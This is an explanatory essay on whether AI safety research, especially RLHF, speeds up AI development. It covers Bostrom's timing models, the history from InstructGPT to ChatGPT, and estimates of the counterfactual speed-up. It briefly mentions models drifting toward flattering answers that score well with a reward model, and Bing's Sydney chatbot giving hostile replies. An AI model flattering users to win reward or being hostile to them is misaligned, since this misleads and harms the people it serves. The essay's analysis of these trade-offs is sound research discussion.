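# Whether AI safety work speeds up AI, and how much leverage goes to the small groups who understand a technology first

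## The two claims and the terms they need

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. People who work on it study how AI systems behave, test them before release and draft rules for the companies that build them. Some critics, including people within the field, suspect that this work also speeds up AI development.

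The first of the two claims is this suspicion that safety work can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. The second is that people who understand a technology before others do can affect when it arrives and how it develops, out of proportion to their number. Either claim could be true without the other. They are connected in practice because anyone who studies the dangers of a technology early has to work out what it will be able to do, and that knowledge is also useful for building it, investing in it or regulating it.

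Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, states the first claim most plainly. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. Much safety research goes into alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as people intend. Nielsen argues that alignment keeps each new system acceptable to consumers, governments and the media, which makes it a more attractive product and so speeds the development of more powerful systems. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that steers a system towards outputs people rate highly and that contributed to ChatGPT's success. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), argues that developers cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable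 system, either for automated research or for release. Unsolved alignment problems may therefore limit capability themselves, and if so, solving them would allow faster progress. Both arguments describe mechanisms that could be real but too weak to matter.

The second claim depends on who can influence a technology's development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, wrote that "we" have some power over how fast technologies develop and potentially over their order, but that the extent of this power depends on how one defines "we". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when AGI becomes possible, which leaves little room for anyone to shift that date, but that company leaders or policymakers may in some scenarios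 deliberately choose to pause before release. A small group could then have a good deal of influence over when AGI is released and hardly any over when it becomes possible.

### Three kinds of speed

"Speeding up AI" can mean bringing forward the date when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside a laboratory. It can also mean bringing forward the date of deployment, when the developer releases a system with that capability, or raising the rate of adoption, which is how widely and quickly people and firms take the system up. Bostrom's 2026 model separates the two dates by setting the launch date equal to the time until AGI is technically deployable plus any pause that people choose after that. His model treats launch as a single event, though he notes that in reality it may be a gradual process of deployment and integration into the economy. "Adoption" here refers to that process.

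A car with better brakes shows that the three need not change together. Suppose a carmaker has a prototype that can reach 250 kilometres an hour but cannot brake safely from that speed, and an engineer then designs better brakes. The car could already reach that speed, so the capability date does not move. If the road authority would have refused to license the car with its old brakes, the new ones bring the date of sale forward. If the car was already on sale, the new brakes may only win over buyers who had thought it dangerous, which speeds up adoption alone. If the authority had already approved the old brakes and no buyer was worried about them, the new ones change none of the three.

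The separation is temporary, because extra sales this year can pay for a more powerful engine next year. In the same way, faster adoption of one AI model can bring forward the capability of its successor. Safety work can also raise capability directly, just as new brakes that happen to be lighter let the car accelerate faster. Researchers call an unintended gain in general capability from AI safety work a capability externality.

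Safety work can also slow things down, and again it matters which of the three slows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI developer that uses 50 percent of its compute, or computing power, for research on stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Suppose the developer wants to do more safety research. If it takes the compute from serving customers, new capabilities still arrive on their original dates, but customers get less use of existing ones. If it takes the compute from capability research, customers keep the services they had, but new capabilities arrive later.

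### Safety work, capability work and the counterfactual speed-up

Safety work here means research, testing and rules intended to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Capability work means research and engineering intended to make AI systems able to do more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another economic model, similarly describes capability research as training stronger models and safety research as making models less likely to cause harm.

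Both definitions classify work by its aim and leave its effects open. If safety work meant only work that adds nothing to capability, the first claim would be false by definition. In practice the effects overlap. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. The economic models put safety and capability research into separate budget lines to keep the mathematics tractable, but a real project may be intended to advance only one and end up advancing both.

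Suppose now that some piece of safety work did contribute to a more capable system. It still does not follow that the system came sooner because of it. The quantity of interest is the counterfactual speed-up:

counterfactual speed-up = date without the work − date with the work

Suppose a small laboratory invents a new method for training household robots and publishes it in 2020. If the next team would have found the method in 2022, the laboratory brought it forward by two years. If a rival team had a nearly finished draft and would have published two months later, the laboratory brought it forward by only two months. The laboratory deserves the same credit for the invention in both cases.

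The answer also depends on whether we are timing the training method or the robots. Suppose household robots also need a cheap battery, which reaches the market only in 2023. The robots then go on sale in 2023 with or without the laboratory's work, even though that work produced the method two years early. The answer depends too on what the laboratory's staff would have done instead. If they would have worked on the battery, their decision to work on the training method may even have delayed the robots.

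Nobody can observe when AI advances would have arrived without safety work, so any estimate of how much that work sped them up depends on assumptions about what other people would have done. The second claim, about the leverage of small groups, needs the same comparison. Founding a company or signing an influential letter shows that a few people took part, but their leverage is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

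### Why the order of technologies matters

The first claim matters because of differential technological development, a strategy that Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, its development probably can't be prevented, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

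Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, later turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders, and named synthetic biology and AI as fields where it may be especially promising. An earlier version of the paper offers clean energy as a precedent, since governments have given preference to low-emission technologies, which are lower-risk substitutes for those that cause climate change. The strategy's success depends on the gap between the dates when the safer and riskier technologies arrive, and a project that changes both dates may leave the gap as it was or make it worse.

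Suppose that a dangerous use of AI will become possible in 2032 and a defence against it in 2034, leaving the world unprotected for two years. A research project brings the defence forward by three years, to 2031. If the danger still arrives in 2032, the defence is ready a year before it. If the project also brings the danger forward by three years, to 2029, the world is still unprotected for two years, but sooner. If it brings the danger forward by four years, to 2028, the world is unprotected for three years, and the project has done harm. Protective work therefore helps only when it brings the defence forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Bostrom likewise called a development neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless it is made by a country one considers responsible.

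Two reports give specific reasons to fear that AI will fall on the wrong side of this rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities. Its example is tools that detect flaws in software, which attackers can use as well as the software's owner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automating more of AI research could speed up both safety and capabilities work, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. It also allows for the opposite outcome, in which stronger defences arrive in time or rapid progress prompts governments to act.

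Nielsen's complaint about alignment applies this strategy, and it depends on what one takes the danger to be. If the danger is that a superintelligent system escapes human control, then alignment is the defence, and hastening it fits the strategy. Nielsen thinks the deeper danger is the power such a system would give to whoever uses it, for instance to design a lethal virus. Alignment protects much less against that. Other groups can build or modify systems without the safeguards, and the commercial success of well-behaved systems makes that power available to everyone sooner. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies have their own reasons to pay for it, and he would rather see people work on governance and on defences outside the companies, which the market undersupplies. He sees alignment as a subsidiary goal that people can pursue in ways that damage the main one,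 but he denies that this amounts to leaving AI unaligned. Someone who rates the risk of losing control much higher than he does can accept nearly all of his reasoning and still conclude that alignment research is worth the speed-up.

### Whether faster is better

Whether safety work speeds up AI is a separate question from whether speeding up AI is good, and people who agree on the first can disagree completely on the second. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as weapons built with nanotechnology.

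Bostrom's 2026 paper sets out the case for developing superintelligence sooner in more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who has to weigh the risk of dying in surgery against the risk of leaving the disease untreated. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it does not kill them. Launching it at a risk *x* of universal death then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success brought only 20 extra years, the threshold would be about 33 percent. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk,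 a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. On this view, a speed-up that comes from real safety progress is good because it both lowers the risk and removes a reason to wait.

People who want more time start from the unsolved problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely while other research pushes the frontier of capability outwards. Developers have to hold back when the frontier is about to leave the safe range. Faster development gives safety researchers less time at each level of capability, and competition tempts companies to move people and machines from safety to capability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found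 nine speakers who argued that rapid progress outpaces safety and foresight. Even on this view, slowing down has a drawback. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months there, and the danger from having a capable model in use accumulates every month.

The two views differ largely in whose interests they count. Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* covers only people now alive. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays can be best if future generations are included. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to cite it for a vague sense that acceleration is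 desirable, despite its caveats. The reply was that concern for existing people is one component of a plausible ethical view. Bostrom also states that no particular policy follows from his models.

The answer can also differ among the three kinds of speed. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a while before full deployment, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. Someone who accepts this advice would welcome an earlier capability date but still object to safety work that merely reassured buyers and shortened the pause. Reliable tests, by contrast, bring the launch forward in his model when a system keeps passing and delay it when the system keeps failing, provided that those in charge base the decision on the results.

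People now alive have different interests in when AGI is launched. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on Bostrom's account they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that some individuals may want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence. People who understand the technology early are well placed to gain all three, so they have a personal stake in the timing that most people do not share.

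## How a safety technique became a product feature

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, found in his study of early electric power that one lagging component can hold back a whole system. He called such a component a reverse salient, after a stretch of an advancing battle line that has stayed behind. In Thomas Edison's direct-current network, the reverse salient was transmission. Carrying low-voltage current over any distance cost too much, so the network could serve only customers near a generator. Edison tried a three-wire layout, storage batteries, and new arrangements of generators. None of these fully solved the problem, but alternating current eventually did.

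The lagging component can also be reliability, as with the car that could reach 250 kilometres an hour but could not brake safely from that speed. If only the brakes are keeping the car off the market, an engineer who improves them to protect pedestrians also makes it possible to sell the car, and the carmaker gains as much as if the engineer had done it for profit.

Language models were in a similar position around 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, and it often treated a request as text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-picked example. A user asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments of the same sort. The paper called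 the model misaligned because predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The same fault made the product useless to a customer who wanted the story.

### How RLHF works

RLHF corrects this fault by using people's choices between outputs to learn what they want. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot easily produce one or write a rule for it.

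Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, and usually train it further on answers written by people. They then give it a prompt and sample several answers. People rank the answers from best to worst, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers make six pairs and nine make 36.

Next, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

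P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss smaller:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

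Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A explains what to do, answer B lists more questions about laundry, and the person comparing them prefers A. The reward model at first gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the model predicts a 38 percent chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is 0.97. After some training, it gives A 1.2 and B 0.2, so the difference is 1, the predicted chance is 73 percent, and the loss falls to 0.31.

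In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read each new answer, which keeps the method affordable. But the reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model trained hard against it can drift towards answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

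score = r − β × log(p_new / p_original)

Here *p_new* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, *p_original* is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. Suppose the useful answer about the jumper earns a reward of 1.2 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.06 and the score is 1.14. A flattering answer earns 1.3 but has become a million times as likely. Its penalty is 0.28 and its score is only 1.02, so training favours the useful answer. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a β a hundred times larger.

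### From a research post to a production team

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led much of the early work, wrote his first post on the subject in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to show it was practical because his more ambitious ideas depended on it. In one of these ideas, iterated amplification, AI systems help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone.

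*Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the cost problem and an early form of the solution, which is to train an evaluator to predict human ratings and then use it to train the main system. The essay suggests that comparisons might work better than scores, since people would have to keep adjusting a scoring scale as the system improved. It presents the expense of human feedback as an obstacle to studying AI control at all, and predicts that safety researchers and the rest of the field will share an interest in making feedback cheaper.

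Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered a first project with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. He and his colleagues then trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious scoring rule. The introduction to their paper gives a commercial reason for the work, then a protective one. It argues that reinforcement learning would have a much greater impact if AI could learn goals that are hard to specify, and that this would also help with the worry that AI systems pursue objectives that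 differ from ours.

The move to language took longer. In mid-2017 Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype with an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a good deal of infrastructure for working with large language models. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began to apply it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

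An early version of the result, InstructGPT, reached customers in January 2021 through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers build on its models. A year later, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the API's default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

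Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for the first stage and ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts for the second. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. For the main test, contractors compared different models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training.

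The contractors who produced the training data preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was also given carefully written examples to help it follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it.

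The two training stages that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT together used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. For the largest model, the supervised training on human-written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day) and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original training. This comparison leaves out the contractors' wages and the experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, money spent on alignment at that time did more good than money spent on larger models.

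OpenAI explained the result by saying that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users found hard to bring out. The procedure used so little computing and data that it could teach the model only a limited amount that was new. If that is right, InstructGPT is closer to the car with better brakes than to one with a stronger engine, because RLHF made existing capabilities useful to far more people and did much less to create new ones.

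The models got worse on some standard tests. The table shows how the largest models scored with no worked examples. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages and reasoning about numbers in them (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Answering questions about a text (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
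| Translating French into English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing the most sensible continuation (HellaSwag, percent correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in the original text recovered most of the loss on two of the tests and turned a loss into a gain on HellaSwag. On DROP, the model stayed far below GPT-3. When both models first saw four other passages with questions, the gap nearly closed, at 33.3 against 35.3, which suggests that the model had kept much of its reading ability. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, and they wanted to keep it low because developers might not adopt a method that makes their models worse at tasks people care about.

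The safety gains were more mixed than the gain in usefulness. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better than GPT-3 without that request. It showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias. When a prompt told it to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

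One reason is that the team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. The order changed only in the final evaluations. The team left the harder question of when a model should refuse a request for later work. So the first commercial version of this alignment technique was mainly a model that did what customers asked.

### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

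OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly became the most widely used AI product yet. People disagree about how much of its success came from RLHF. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably between the two. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation with ordinary users and had made it easy to try. He added that people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought ordinary supervised training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

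The InstructGPT experiment bears on this disagreement because it included a model that had learned only from human-written answers. Contractors preferred that model to GPT-3, so imitation alone achieved part of the improvement. But they preferred the full InstructGPT to the imitation-only model about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, which other researchers had assembled without RLHF. Contractors chose InstructGPT over these versions 78 and 79 percent of the time. Part of that advantage came from training on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made, which were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark easily, such as classification. Even so, RLHF looks like a real improvement over its rivals at the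 time.

Preference tests on ordinary prompts may also miss the rare failures that matter most to a large company. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, because Microsoft appeared to have used the next best method. His argument rested on another forum writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained the system. Another commenter pointed out that two models with similar average scores can differ greatly once users try to make them misbehave. If so, RLHF was valuable to a business partly because it prevented rare but embarrassing failures, which is close to what a safety researcher wants from it.

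The two also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano believed that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, had led the team that built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives of his own, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. Their answers lead to very different estimates of RLHF's effect on AI progress, whether measured in days or dollars.

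### What has joined RLHF since

Developers of current models still train on human preferences, but they have added cheaper sources of feedback. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers against a list of written principles and makes many of the judgements contractors would otherwise make. This reduces the cost of human feedback, which had concerned alignment researchers from the start. In 2023 Christiano was looking forward to better feedback from combining human and AI work, which he expected would also make AI systems more useful.

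Rewards that a computer can check have a different origin from RLHF. When a model solves a mathematics problem or writes a program, software can compare the answer with the known solution or run the program against tests, so training doesn't need a reward model to predict human judgments. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely in this way, then used preference-based reward models in a later stage to make it more helpful and less harmful. Checkable rewards work best where success is easy to define, whereas RLHF was developed for goals that nobody could define precisely. Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming therefore owes less to RLHF than ChatGPT did, though it still draws on experience with training language models by reinforcement learning.

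Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, has had a smaller commercial role. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on detectors that read a model's internal activity to find personal information in users' messages. The detectors protect users' privacy but do not make the model better at its tasks. To show that interpretability brings the kind of gain that RLHF did, someone would have to compare a model with and without it on real customers' requests, as the InstructGPT team did for RLHF.

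Some of the techniques that RLHF was supposed to lead to took much longer to work. In debate, which Irving wanted to develop, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question too difficult to settle alone. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later judged that they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the most convincing argument against the importance of his early work, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked better with small models.

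## How much safety research speeds up AI development

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Habryka challenged him in the discussion below it. Both eventually estimated how much that work had sped up AI. Their estimates are guesses, but both men showed the steps in their reasoning, so readers can see which steps they disagreed on.

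### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the release of GPT-3 had also affected AI investment, and he thought that giving each of them this much credit would add up to far more than the actual change.

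Habryka then put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50 percent from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that half, which seemed plausible to him for the biggest AI product in years.

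Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower total than Habryka's, but he could accept $10 billion as a 2 to 5 percent addition to the broader one. He also supported Habryka's case by arguing that independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them worth $10 billion each typically produce a net swing of only $100 billion. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, because if each of four large companies had invested $50 billion, each would have needed roughly 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed that the major companies had invested $50 billion together, and $10 billion is 20 percent of that.

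Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress rose in proportion to spending, the one-year increase would add between 1 and 2.6 weeks of progress. Christiano's one-year estimate is lower because he expected diminishing returns. All things considered, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

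Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to four. Much of the difference comes from Habryka's assumption that the money ChatGPT attracted would hasten AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go straight into AGI research. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range. The multiplier is the weakest part of Habryka's estimate, since he based it on an earlier guess that he described as random. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than either of them expected.

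These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate implies a speed-up of four to eight weeks. Christiano thought RLHF deserved much less, because training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days. His guess can't be compared directly with Habryka's estimate for a product, because it measures one person's contribution and includes his part in early language model training as well as RLHF.

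### An estimate for the whole field

Christiano has also offered a more general estimate, which covers all safety researchers. It multiplies three numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1 to 10 percent depending on how broadly one defines safety. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores the side effects speeds up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent. C is the harm from a month of extra capability progress divided by the good from a month of extra safety progress. He guessed 10.

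If A is 10 percent, one month of work by all safety researchers brings capabilities forward by 10 percent of 10 percent of a month, or about seven hours. Since an hour of capability progress does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, those seven hours cancel about three days of the month's safety progress, or a tenth of it. If A is 1 percent, the loss is only a hundredth.

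| Assumption | A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's low case | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Christiano's high case | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Safety work helps capabilities as much as capability work does | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Safety work helps capabilities ten times as much | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| The same, with few safety researchers | 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
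| A month of capability progress is far more harmful | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

The work does more harm than good once the last column passes 100 percent. Raising A alone cannot push it past that point, because with B at 10 percent and C at 10, everyone in AI would have to be a safety researcher for the work to break even. One can also measure A in computing power instead of people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses a reference split of 5 percent for safety research and 50 percent for capability research, which makes A about 9 percent. That split is also an assumption of the model, but it falls within Christiano's range.

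B matters much more, and Christiano thought he and other people in AI safety disagreed about it most. Many of them seemed to put it near 100 percent, and some near 1,000 percent for the best alignment work. He agreed that a B of 100 percent would make side effects worth thinking about, and that 1,000 percent would make them a major factor in choosing projects.

C is the hardest to estimate because it compares two things that nobody has measured in the same units. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, the central unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. Christiano expected C to rise over time, because once governments and companies are busy preparing for AI, losing a month also means losing a month of their preparation. In 2018 hardly anyone was preparing, so he thought a lost week mattered less then.

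The formula also assumes that safety research makes AI safer. If only a tenth of it does, the benefit is ten times smaller and Christiano's high case breaks even. He granted this, but said that critics who believe it should complain that the research doesn't work, which would be a good reason to stop doing it even if it didn't speed up AI.

He thought the estimate was still too pessimistic about safety work. It assumed that only capability research brings AI closer, whereas he attributed less than 30 percent of progress toward AI to research and the rest to better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce. This lowered his own estimate to about 1 percent. Avoiding side effects also has a drawback, since researchers who rule out many topics crowd into those that remain.

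Christiano's two sets of guesses do not fit together well. A times B gives a speed-up of 0.1 to 1 percent from all safety researchers combined, yet he credited himself alone with a few tenths of a percent. His work on training language models may explain part of the gap, because it was closer to capability work. The other likely explanation is that side effects are very uneven. If most safety projects add almost nothing to capabilities while one in a hundred adds a great deal, an average B of 10 percent is little use for judging a particular project. He says that the details of a case can overturn the general estimate. He also thinks there is a better argument that safety-minded people sped up AI by deliberately helping to train large language models in the first place.

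### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano defended RLHF mainly by arguing that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that an idea can go unused for years even when it seems obvious to those who know it. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure. The essay's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. A small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then began training models to reason this way.

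The example shows that the delay before someone else has an idea can be long, but it has to be estimated case by case. The delay also limits the benefit. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, the early work gave safety researchers at most a two-year head start on whatever came next. Christiano accepts this and says that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

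The essay also warns that small speed-ups would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own because others would soon have caused it. Christiano's general estimate accounts for this, because A counts all the safety researchers at once. The estimate would go wrong only if their effects on capabilities reinforced one another.

### Does delay build an overhang?

An overhang is unused potential that builds up during a delay and allows a faster jump afterwards. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly. Slower growth in spending has a similar effect, because a company that has spent little can multiply its budget quickly. He would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He thought overhangs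 cancelled most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

The opposing essay argues that using up an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities. A trick that gets more out of today's model will also be used in tomorrow's, so all later progress comes sooner. One commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, pressing a button makes half of the remaining capability research happen at once, and then all capability research stops until the world catches up with its original schedule. This gives people early warning without making AGI arrive sooner. In the second, AGI requires only one trick that nobody has used yet, so using it brings AGI immediately. RLHF lies somewhere between these cases, and ChatGPT moved it towards the second, because companies responded to the warning by investing more.

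How people use the delay also matters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer that pauses capability research has more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability (the overhang), but its safety researchers can keep working during the pause. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing ahead takes that time away from them.

Christiano's reply rests on his view that most useful safety work will happen on systems close to being dangerous, because only those will show the failures that matter. If so, an earlier delay would do little for safety. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a study of published safety research, partly supports this view. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, made safety techniques more effective and showed the behaviour under study more realistically, but researchers could usually do the core of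 the work on weaker models. Evaluation depended more on capable models, with a median score of 3, than interpretability (2) or theory (1). The study covers only published research, so it cannot identify projects that researchers never attempted because the models were too weak.

### Does early work count for more?

The opposing essay's other argument is that a small early push to AI capabilities should become a large one later, because capabilities grow roughly exponentially for a time. The essay compares this to an extra $2 billion of investment, which would be worth over $12 billion after ten years of 20 percent annual growth.

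The absolute gain does grow, but under exponential growth the time saved does not. Let capability C grow at a constant rate k:

dC/dt = kC

Suppose capability doubles every eight months and one discovery raises it by 10 percent. The field would have made the same gain without the discovery in about 1.1 months, so every later level of capability arrives about 1.1 months sooner. The speedup is the same whether the discovery comes ten years or one year before AGI. A commenter raised this objection to the essay and added that the "small" push in its graph saved between a third and a half of all the time left.

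Compounding does favour early work if the growth rate itself rises with capability. In the simplest version, dC/dt = kC² with k constant, capability reaches all very high levels at nearly the same date. If that date is ten years away, a discovery that raises capability by 10 percent brings it forward by almost 11 months. If it is two years away, the same discovery saves only about two months. In both models, a discovery saves the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. When the growth rate rises with capability, that time is longer at the start.

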